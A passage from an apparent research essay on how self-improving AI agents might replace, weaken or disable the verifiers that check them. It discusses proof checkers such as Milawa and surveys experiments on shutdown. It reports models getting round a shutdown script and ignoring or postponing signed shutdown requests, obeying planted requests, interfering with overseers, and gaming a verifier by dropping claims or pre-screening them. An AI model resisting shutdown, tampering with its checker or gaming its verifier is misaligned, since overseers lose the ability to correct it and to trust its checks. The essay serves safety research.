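The fidelity claim is about a mathematical definition of the new checker, but the computer runs a program. If the program differed from the definition, the proof would give no protection. The kernel therefore creates the program from the same definition and does not let users redefine the kernel's functions. It also withholds the print command from functions defined in the logic, so that a new checker cannot print a false theorem as though the kernel had accepted it. These measures guard against tampering from inside Milawa. An agent that could rewrite files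 on the same computer could bypass them all by altering the kernel.

Users still have to trust the hardware, the operating system, a small unverified program that starts Jitawa, and HOL4. Myreen and Davis could prove Milawa's logic sound in HOL4 because HOL4's logic is considerably stronger. Their proof has the same structure as T₇'s approval of T₆, with the stronger theory showing that the weaker one is reliable. Anyone who doubted HOL4 would need another theory to prove it sound.

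### Why conservative replacement avoids the obstacle

The Löbian obstacle concerns proofs that a checker is sound, and the fidelity claim is a weaker statement:

- Soundness: if the new checker accepts a proof of φ, then φ is true.
- Fidelity: if the new checker accepts a proof of φ, then the original checker would accept some proof of φ.

If the logic were inconsistent, every statement would have a proof that the original checker accepts, so the fidelity claim would still hold. A proof of fidelity therefore does not establish consistency, and Gödel's theorem does not prevent the logic from proving fidelity.

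Users must still trust the logic, but they make that decision when they choose to rely on the original checker. When the new checker accepts a proof, the kernel records the conclusion as a theorem without requiring a proof in the logic that doing so is justified.

Weaver suggests a similar remedy for his machine. The designers can let it take an action when it proves that a certain sentence is provable, as well as when it proves the sentence itself. The machine can then act on its assistant's report without checking every line. Weaver also shows that this rule is not always enough. A machine may be able to prove that each of the statements A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on is provable, but be unable to prove that all of them are true. This happens when A(n) is the statement that n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1, because proving all of them true would mean proving that the machine's own system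 is consistent.

Weaver's more ambitious remedy adds the notion of an "assertible" sentence, one with a perfect rational justification. The extended system proves that all its own theorems are assertible, but it has no axiom that leads from "A is assertible" to A, because such an axiom would make it inconsistent. A machine could instead be allowed to act on assertible sentences. Weaver proves that if the original axioms are true, the extended system never proves that a false statement of arithmetic is assertible. Designers would still have to ensure that a machine with such a rule avoided the procrastination paradox.

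Conservative replacement would require changing the warehouse agent's architecture. The checker accepts an action only with a proof about expected utility, and a proof of fidelity does not show that the agent will do well under the new checker. The designers would have to add a separate rule, like SWITCH, that lets the agent replace its checker after proving the fidelity claim. They would be deciding in advance that anything provable in T is good enough to act on, as they already did when they installed the first checker.

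Such a rule would prevent the new checker from accepting too much but not from accepting too little. Davis and Myreen point out that a checker that accepted no proofs would be safe to install but useless. In Milawa, somebody would notice immediately. In the warehouse, such a checker would leave the agent with only its fallback action. It would also reject the proof for any later replacement, so the agent could not use the same rule to undo the change unless somebody had already proved the fidelity claim for another checker. Designers might therefore also require the new checker to accept everything the old one did, as Milawa's higher levels do.

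### Which changes a verifier could approve

Of the four kinds of change to a verifier, replacing it with a faster one of equal strength is the easiest. The agent proves that the new checker accepts only what the old logic could prove, and the old checker checks the proof. Ten successive replacements in Milawa show that this is feasible for a real program, at least for one written in a logic designed for the purpose.

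A conservative replacement can matter more to an agent than the word "conservative" suggests, because no agent has unlimited time or memory. The original Milawa checker could in principle accept every theorem that the level 11 checker accepts, but some of the proofs it would need are too long to fit on any computer. If the warehouse agent has good planners whose proofs are too long for its current checker, a conservative replacement could approve them, and the agent would then have less to gain from disabling its checker.

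The same point applies to Moser and colleagues' artificial program, a real improvement that every sound verifier must reject. Their verifier always halts, so its rejection of the program is a finite calculation. Ordinary arithmetic can prove the result of any such calculation, and the rejection implies that the program is an improvement. So if the verifier's theory includes arithmetic, a replacement that also accepts the program is still conservative with respect to that theory, even though the old verifier rejected the program.

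A logically stronger verifier accepts proofs of statements that the old theory cannot prove. Suppose the overseers add the axiom that ZFC is consistent. The new verifier would accept a one-line proof of that axiom, but the old verifier would accept no proof of it, so the fidelity claim would be false. In a warehouse, the missing axioms are more likely to concern machinery than set theory. An engineer might measure the brakes on the new robots and find that they always stop within a metre. With that fact as an axiom, the agent could prove that several blocked planners are safe. The old verifier could not approve the new axiom, because no proof from the old axioms shows how well the brakes work, so the overseers would have to judge the measurement themselves.

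Proof can only partly settle whether to change a safety specification. Suppose the present checker requires a proof that the yearly chance of injuring a worker is below 1%, and the overseers want to lower the limit to 0.5%. Any plan that meets the new limit also meets the old one, so the old checker could confirm that the change allows no new plans. It could not approve a change from 1% to 2%, or the replacement of the injury limit with a noise limit. The overseers must decide whether 0.5% is the right limit, because mathematical proof cannot settle that. A rule that allowed only tighter limits would also prevent them from loosening a limit they had set too tight by mistake.

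Removing the verifier fails the fidelity test. A verifier that accepted everything would accept a proof of 0 = 1, so it could be faithful to the original logic only if that logic were inconsistent. The suggester-verifier architecture, however, allows the agent to remove its verifier if it can prove that removal is at least as good as the fallback. A separate rule for changes to the verifier protects it only if the agent has no other way to change it. If the agent can also treat removal as an ordinary action, it will use whichever route is easier.

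The overseers therefore need a way to install a verifier without the old one's approval. They would use it for new axioms, looser limits and anything else that the old verifier would rightly refuse. The agent may gain or lose by what the overseers install, which gives it the same reasons to influence them as a shutdown button does. Self-approval leaves fewer replacements with this problem, but they include the changes to values and assumptions that overseers most need to control.

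### The claim of an endless regress

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Jose Pascual Gumbau Mezquita, 2026), a preprint, reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion about verifiers that check other verifiers. It starts from Rice's theorem, which shows that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. The preprint applies the theorem to the property of staying safe, or staying unsafe, after the next self-modification, and concludes that no algorithm can certify in advance that a self-modifying system will remain safe.

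According to the preprint, adding supervisors does not help. A supervisor that can check a general AI must be just as general, so it too modifies itself and needs its own supervisor. However many supervisors are added, the top one is always uncertified.

The theorem about towers assumes that every supervisor modifies itself, so it does not apply to a frozen verifier. Gumbau Mezquita replies that a supervisor weaker than the system it checks can always be fooled. The proof considers a supervisor that observes a program's behaviour on only some inputs, and shows that the program can be altered to misbehave on another input. This is a weakness of testing, including the statistical gates that some self-improving systems use, but a proof checker does not have to observe behaviour on any input. Milawa's fidelity claim covers every proof that the new checker could accept, and the kernel checks the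 argument for that claim in finite time.

Rice's theorem also allows a verifier that sometimes refuses good programs, because it rules out only a procedure that gives the right answer for every program. The preprint accepts this trade-off when it discusses proof-carrying code, which requires the AI to attach a proof of safety before it acts. The check is fast, but the AI cannot take safe actions whose proofs are too complex. The designers of a frozen verifier accept the same limitation.

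One of the preprint's central corollaries is false as stated. The corollary is that, under the theorem's conditions, no algorithm can decide whether a program known to be safe will still be safe after the next modification. The preprint's own example is a counterexample. In it, a program counts as safe if it returns an answer for every input, and a modified program returns an answer for at most one input. No program is safe after the modification, so an algorithm that always answers "no" is always right. The theorem still holds, because no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program is safe to begin with. But an agent under a verifier starts with a system that has already passed a check, and the corollary is wrong about such systems.

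Gumbau Mezquita has a stronger case in saying that no higher verifier certifies the last one in a finite chain. For Milawa, that last verifier is HOL4. But the chain does not have to grow when the agent improves. After ten replacements, Milawa's users still had to trust the same kernel as before the first, and an eleventh would not require them to trust anything new.

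## Experiments with language models and self-improving systems

The theorems about indifference assume an agent with an exact utility function, and nobody can write one down for a language model. Researchers can still observe what a model does when told to stop, and whether training changes that behaviour. Other groups run systems that rewrite themselves under a checker, and at least one lets the checker change during the run. Any links between the two kinds of study are inferences.

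### Getting round a shutdown script

Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes a 2026 experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems, which the models fetched one at a time by running a small program. Partway through, they were told that the next run would trigger a script that shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later questions. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

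Telling the models to comply with shutdown requests cut resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the instructions added that it should comply even if this interfered with its task. The rate fell to 2% when the instructions put shutdown above everything else.

Thorstad writes that Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, eliminated resistance to shutdown in three leading models by also telling them that they could shut themselves down by continuing to run the same program. The models complied even when they knew that a more capable system would replace them.

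A model that gets around a shutdown script is disabling the button, so these results are relevant to tampering. But they fit the theorems poorly. An agent that prefers to keep running would not stop interfering just because someone explained the procedure more clearly. The effect of wording suggests that the models were mostly unsure whether the task or the shutdown took priority, although it does not rule out a weak preference for continuing.

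Designers could similarly tell an agent that its checker's verdict takes priority over its task. But a self-improving system may not keep that instruction. Li and colleagues' proof agents, for example, can rewrite their own prompts, so a later version might lack the sentence that led an earlier one to accept the verdict.

### Genuine and forged requests

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven newer models on a wider range of work. They cut off recordings of agents at work at sampled points, inserted a shutdown request and asked a model to respond. The recordings came from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) and Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks), and from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions. With 50 recordings from each source, six requests and ten cut-off points, they ran 63,000 tests across the seven models.

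The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. Four of the seven models stayed at or below 1.1% on both benchmarks and always complied on SWE-chat. No commands ran on the benchmarks, so those tests measured whether a model agreed to stop, not whether it could sabotage a shutdown. They are more relevant to authorised replacement than to tampering.

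In these tests, the models could check whether a request carried the operator's digital signature. Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller set of tests without signatures, and another set in which they planted shutdown requests in files and query results that the models read while working. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench.

| Model | Ignored a genuine request, signature check available | Ignored a genuine request, no check | Obeyed a planted request, no check |
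|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without signatures, the models that most readily obeyed genuine requests also tended to obey planted ones. Overseers who want to replace a verifier would face the same problem. If the warehouse agent installs a checker whenever it receives a message requesting one, anyone who can write to its files can weaken its checks, but if it distrusts all such messages, the overseers cannot install a better checker. Signed requests should help, as in Holtman's design with signed permits, but planted requests appeared only in runs without the signature check, so the table does not show how much protection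 the check would give.

Models did not always stop, even when the signature was valid. On SWE-chat, 60.8% of the failures to comply came after the system had confirmed the signature. In one case, Kimi verified a request and then postponed the shutdown because it had finished a repair but not submitted it. A separate model classified the reasons the models gave for not complying. It labeled 12% of the failures on SWE-bench, 22% on Terminal-Bench and 26% on SWE-chat as cases of putting the task ahead of the request. Biyani and colleagues caution that these labels do not establish the models' real motives.

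Some models treated an order to stop as a deadline. After receiving a message that it had used 95% of its token budget and must terminate, Kimi wrote that it needed to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out. Similarly, an agent that learned a stricter checker would arrive on Monday might rush to get its questionable planners approved by the old one. Overseers could prevent this by pausing approvals when they announce the change.

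### Training a model to be neutral

Thornley's proposal for the shutdown problem, an agent with preferences only between futures of the same length, is one of the few designs that researchers have tested on trained models. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) reported the first experiments, which trained simple agents in a single grid world. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to neural networks and language models.

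The agent plays the same game many times, and can press a button that makes the game longer. In run i, its reward for collecting a coin of value c is

r(c) = λ^(a − (i−1)/k) · c/m

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, a is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the most the agent could collect in a game of that length. Suppose λ is 0.9 and there are two lengths. If the agent chose the long game in the first two runs, choosing it again in the third multiplies its reward by 0.9, while choosing the short game multiplies it by about 1.11. The agent cannot remember its earlier choices, so it cannot alternate between lengths, and its best strategy is to choose at random.

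Agents trained this way with PPO, a standard algorithm, scored 0.75 out of 1 for neutrality on 200 unseen grid worlds, while conventionally trained agents scored 0. The neutrality-trained agents also collected a larger share of the coins available for the length they chose, 0.74 compared with 0.67. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing lengths at random kept these agents from memorising the training games.

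They then trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written versions of the game. In a separate test, the model could reduce oversight and earn more by influencing a human overseer. The conventionally trained model did this on 91% of prompts, and the one trained to be neutral did it on 47%. With only two options, a model that picked at random would have scored about 50%, so this result alone cannot show whether the model had become neutral or merely erratic.

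A later write-up of the project, also called *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, gives better evidence from two larger models. In its main test, influencing the time of shutdown raises the model's expected score but lowers its score for each possible run length. For example, suppose a short run is worth 10 and a long run 20, and the two are equally likely. Interfering makes the long run 90% likely but reduces the value of both by 1. An ordinary maximiser interferes because its expected score rises from 15 to 18, but a neutral agent does not, because it would score lower whichever run length it got.

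The models had trained only on choices with certain outcomes, so these gambles were new to them. Training cut the average probability of interfering from 0.62 to 0.30 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.42 to 0.23 for Llama-3.1-8B. The share of prompts on which interfering was the most likely choice fell from 59% to under 1% for Qwen and from 53% to zero for Llama. Both average probabilities ended well below one half, so training did more than make the models choose at random. In control tests, Qwen became nearly indifferent when interfering cost nothing, as the theory predicts, but Llama avoided interfering even when interfering would have led to a better result at every length.

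The test corresponds to an agent influencing whether its overseers replace its verifier. The remaining probabilities would matter more for a verifier than for a shutdown button because the agent would have many more opportunities to interfere. If an agent had an independent 30% chance of interfering at each of ten reviews, it would have about a 97% chance of interfering at least once.

According to a reply in the comments on the write-up, the design gives no guarantee about subagents. The reply adds that exact copies of a neutral agent would also be neutral, and that making a capable copy without the neutrality would probably require a new training process. This is somewhat reassuring for systems that rewrite only the code and prompts around a language model, because neutrality trained into the model's parameters would survive the rewrite. But Schlatter and colleagues' results suggest that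 new prompts could still change how the same model behaves.

### What self-improving systems keep fixed

The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) rewrites its own code and ranks the new versions by their scores on a coding benchmark that it does not control. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues argue that systems can outgrow a fixed criterion or learn to exploit it.

Li and colleagues avoid the first problem by changing what their proof agents have to prove while keeping the Lean checker fixed. Nothing changes until the best agent in a generation solves more than 30% of the current problems. The system then retires some of the problems that every agent solved, and substitutes harder ones once the best agent has solved at least 70% at the current level. The best agent from this run solved 45.1% of the held-out problems, compared with 32.0% for the best agent from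 a run whose problems never changed. Li and colleagues tested more agents from the changing run than from the fixed one, which gave the changing run more chances of a high score.

Lean can stay fixed because the standard for a correct proof does not change. Scientific papers have no such checker, so Iacob and colleagues let their evaluators improve too. Their system divides its search into periods called epochs. Within an epoch, one frozen evaluator grades every agent while the system develops possible replacements. At the end of the epoch, a program compares the evaluators on a fixed set of labelled examples, such as olympiad proofs graded by humans, and installs the one with the highest score, keeping the old evaluator if there is a tie.

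The comparison uses a cautious estimate of accuracy. If an evaluator gets S examples right and F wrong, its score is a low percentile of the distribution Beta(1 + S, 1 + F). At the 5th percentile, an evaluator with 80 right answers out of 100 scores about 0.73, while one with 9 out of 10 scores only 0.64, so the system ranks the one with more evidence higher. After a replacement, the system deletes all results that depended on the old evaluator so that it never mixes old and new evaluators' scores.

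The program decides each replacement by applying a rule that people chose and labels they supplied in advance, so neither a person nor the agent approves it. Iacob and colleagues prove that if the program could measure accuracy on the labelled examples exactly, every replacement would be an improvement. If its estimates can be off by as much as η, the new evaluator may be worse than the old one by up to 2η. Milawa's proofs give a stronger guarantee, but only for a checker whose standard of correctness people can state in logic.

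On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, the best agent passed 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for a similar search with a fixed evaluator. On another benchmark, Polyglot, the figures were 71.7% and 69.9%. The new system had an AI code reviewer as well as the usual tests, so these comparisons alone do not show how much of the gain came from replacing the reviewer. In paper writing, the acceptance rate rose from 21.8% to 40.5%, but the judges were AI reviewers. In *The Red Queen hypothesis*, a University of Cambridge news article about the project, the team stresses that the work is preliminary.

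Overseers of a self-interested agent might worry that its edits can shape the candidates to replace its reviewer, even though the current reviewer stays frozen. Of the accepted code changes, 83% in the DeepSWE run and 90% on Polyglot altered parts that the coding agent shared with its reviewer. An agent that wanted a lenient reviewer could try to exploit this, and the labelled examples would catch only faults that affected results on those examples. In some experiments, Iacob and colleagues add a safeguard that rewards candidate reviewers for rejecting work the old reviewer had accepted. With this safeguard, the paper reviewer became equally strict on human and AI work.

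*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that runs language-model agents and lets them extend their own tools but not their permissions. L3M and the agents' new tools are both written in Lean. Each tool's type, a formal description that Lean checks, lists the permissions the tool needs, and L3M admits the tool only if the agent already has them. A change that breaks one of L3M's proved properties does not compile.

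Eisenach and colleagues prove that an agent cannot grant itself permissions, and that a child agent never receives more permissions than its parent has. This resembles the rule that the warehouse's overseers would need for programs in the second building, because the limits extend to everything the agent starts. A person can still change an agent's permissions by editing a file that the agent cannot write to. One gap in the proofs is that no theorem shows that the build process stops agents from forging permissions, as it is meant to. The limits also apply only to what an agent can reach, so an agent could stay within them and still install a bad planner.

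| System | What can change | What stays fixed | Who or what can change the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code | The benchmark | Nothing during the run |
| Li and colleagues | Workflow, prompts, tools and the choice of problems | Lean and the scoring code | Nothing during the run |
| Iacob and colleagues | Agents and their evaluators | Labelled examples and the scoring program | A fixed rule, between epochs |
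| Eisenach and colleagues | Tools and the agent's copy of its prompts | Rules limiting permissions | A person or a parent agent can change the permissions, within those rules |

All four designs try to stop the agent's decisions from affecting its verifier, so they provide little evidence about what an agent would do if its decisions could affect the verifier.

### A verifier under pressure

An agent can also defeat a verifier without changing it. Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?*, studied a language model that designs machine-learning systems and explains its choices. Their verifier tests the explanations. If the agent claims that a certain column of data matters, the verifier removes the column, retrains the system and measures how far its performance Q falls. For a design P with n claims, the score is

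(1/n) Σ max(0, Q(P) − Q(P with the claim reversed))

Lee and colleagues list four ways in which such a verifier can fail:

- Silence: the verifier gives no usable signal, for instance because every fall in performance is too small to distinguish from noise.
- Untested: the score has so little weight that the agent has no reason to exploit it.
- Claim minimisation: the agent raises its average by making fewer claims.
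- Oracle exploitation: the agent consults the verifier before committing itself, and keeps only the claims that pass.

Claim minimisation raises the score because the score is an average over the claims. If two of eight claims each account for a fall of 0.08 and the rest make no difference, the score is 0.02. Dropping the other six raises it to 0.08 without improving the design.

To find out whether the agent had any reason to game the verifier, Lee and colleagues divided the verifier's average contribution to the agent's objective by the standard deviation of the accuracy scores. In their original system, this ratio was between 0.007 and 0.089, so the verifier had hardly any influence and the absence of gaming meant little. They then raised the ratio above 40, but the agent still reduced its claims only when they explained the scoring and told it to. They attribute its failure to do so unprompted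 mostly to short runs and to feedback that left out the number of claims.

When the agent could consult the verifier in advance, it kept claims that passed, but their faithfulness on unseen data fell. Lee and colleagues found fewer claims and a higher pass rate on four of six datasets, but they call the evidence preliminary. They used one model and three random seeds, and the scoring method may explain part of the fall in faithfulness. Held-out scores from two runs of the same configuration could differ by a factor of 2.7.

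Their verifier contributes to the agent's reward rather than acting as a gate, but an agent that could consult a gate in advance could filter its proposals in the same way. It would not need to tamper with a checker whose errors it could already exploit. The untested case also matters for self-improving systems. If a checker rarely blocks anything the agent would gain from, an agent that leaves it alone may be neutral, or may just lack a reason to interfere.

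### Testing the choice directly

None of these experiments lets an agent trained for indifference choose whether to keep, upgrade or remove its verifier. The following design would combine parts of them to offer that choice.

Researchers would put a language-model agent in charge of a simulated warehouse on an isolated computer. The agent would write planners, and a checker would decide which ones took effect. In each round, the agent could work under the current checker, ask its overseers for another, install one itself or turn the checker off. The replacement checkers would include a faster one, a stronger one and one with a different safety specification.

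The researchers would compare an ordinary model with one trained to be neutral about when it is shut down and one trained to be neutral about which checker its overseers install. To train the third, they could adapt Thornley's reward to count earlier choices of the same checker instead of the same trajectory length. They would have to leave "no checker" out of the options so that the model did not learn to choose it at random. The model trained only on shutdown is the most informative. If it interfered with its checker as often as the ordinary model did, neutrality about shutdown would not have carried over to the checker.

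The researchers would need to record several kinds of behaviour separately, because an agent could pass on one and fail on another.

| Behaviour | Test |
|---|---|
| Influence | Does the agent give up some of its score to change the overseers' decision? |
| Tampering | Does it weaken, bypass or turn off the checker itself? |
| Compliance | Does it accept a signed replacement and refuse a forged one? |
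| Upkeep | Does it repair the installer for new checkers when this costs it 0.01? |
| Successors | Does its next version still submit proposals to the checker? |

They would also vary how much the agent could gain by tampering. If the fallback is worth 0.50 and disabling the checker lowers the score by 0.05, an agent that maximises its score should tamper when a blocked planner is worth more than 0.55. If the ordinary model tampered at about the same rate whatever the planner was worth, but stopped when the instructions became clearer, confusion would be a better explanation than incentives. If it never tampered at all, the test would be too weak to reveal an effect of training.

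Detecting rare failures would require many trials. If an agent left its checker alone in 300 independent trials, its true rate of tampering could still be as high as about 1%. At that rate, an agent that rewrote itself 100 times would have a 63% chance of tampering at least once. The agent might also behave better because it recognised that it was being tested. Biyani and colleagues found that AI judges were less likely to recognise a test built from real developers' conversations than one built from a benchmark. Researchers running this experiment could therefore insert the choice of checker into recordings of ordinary work.
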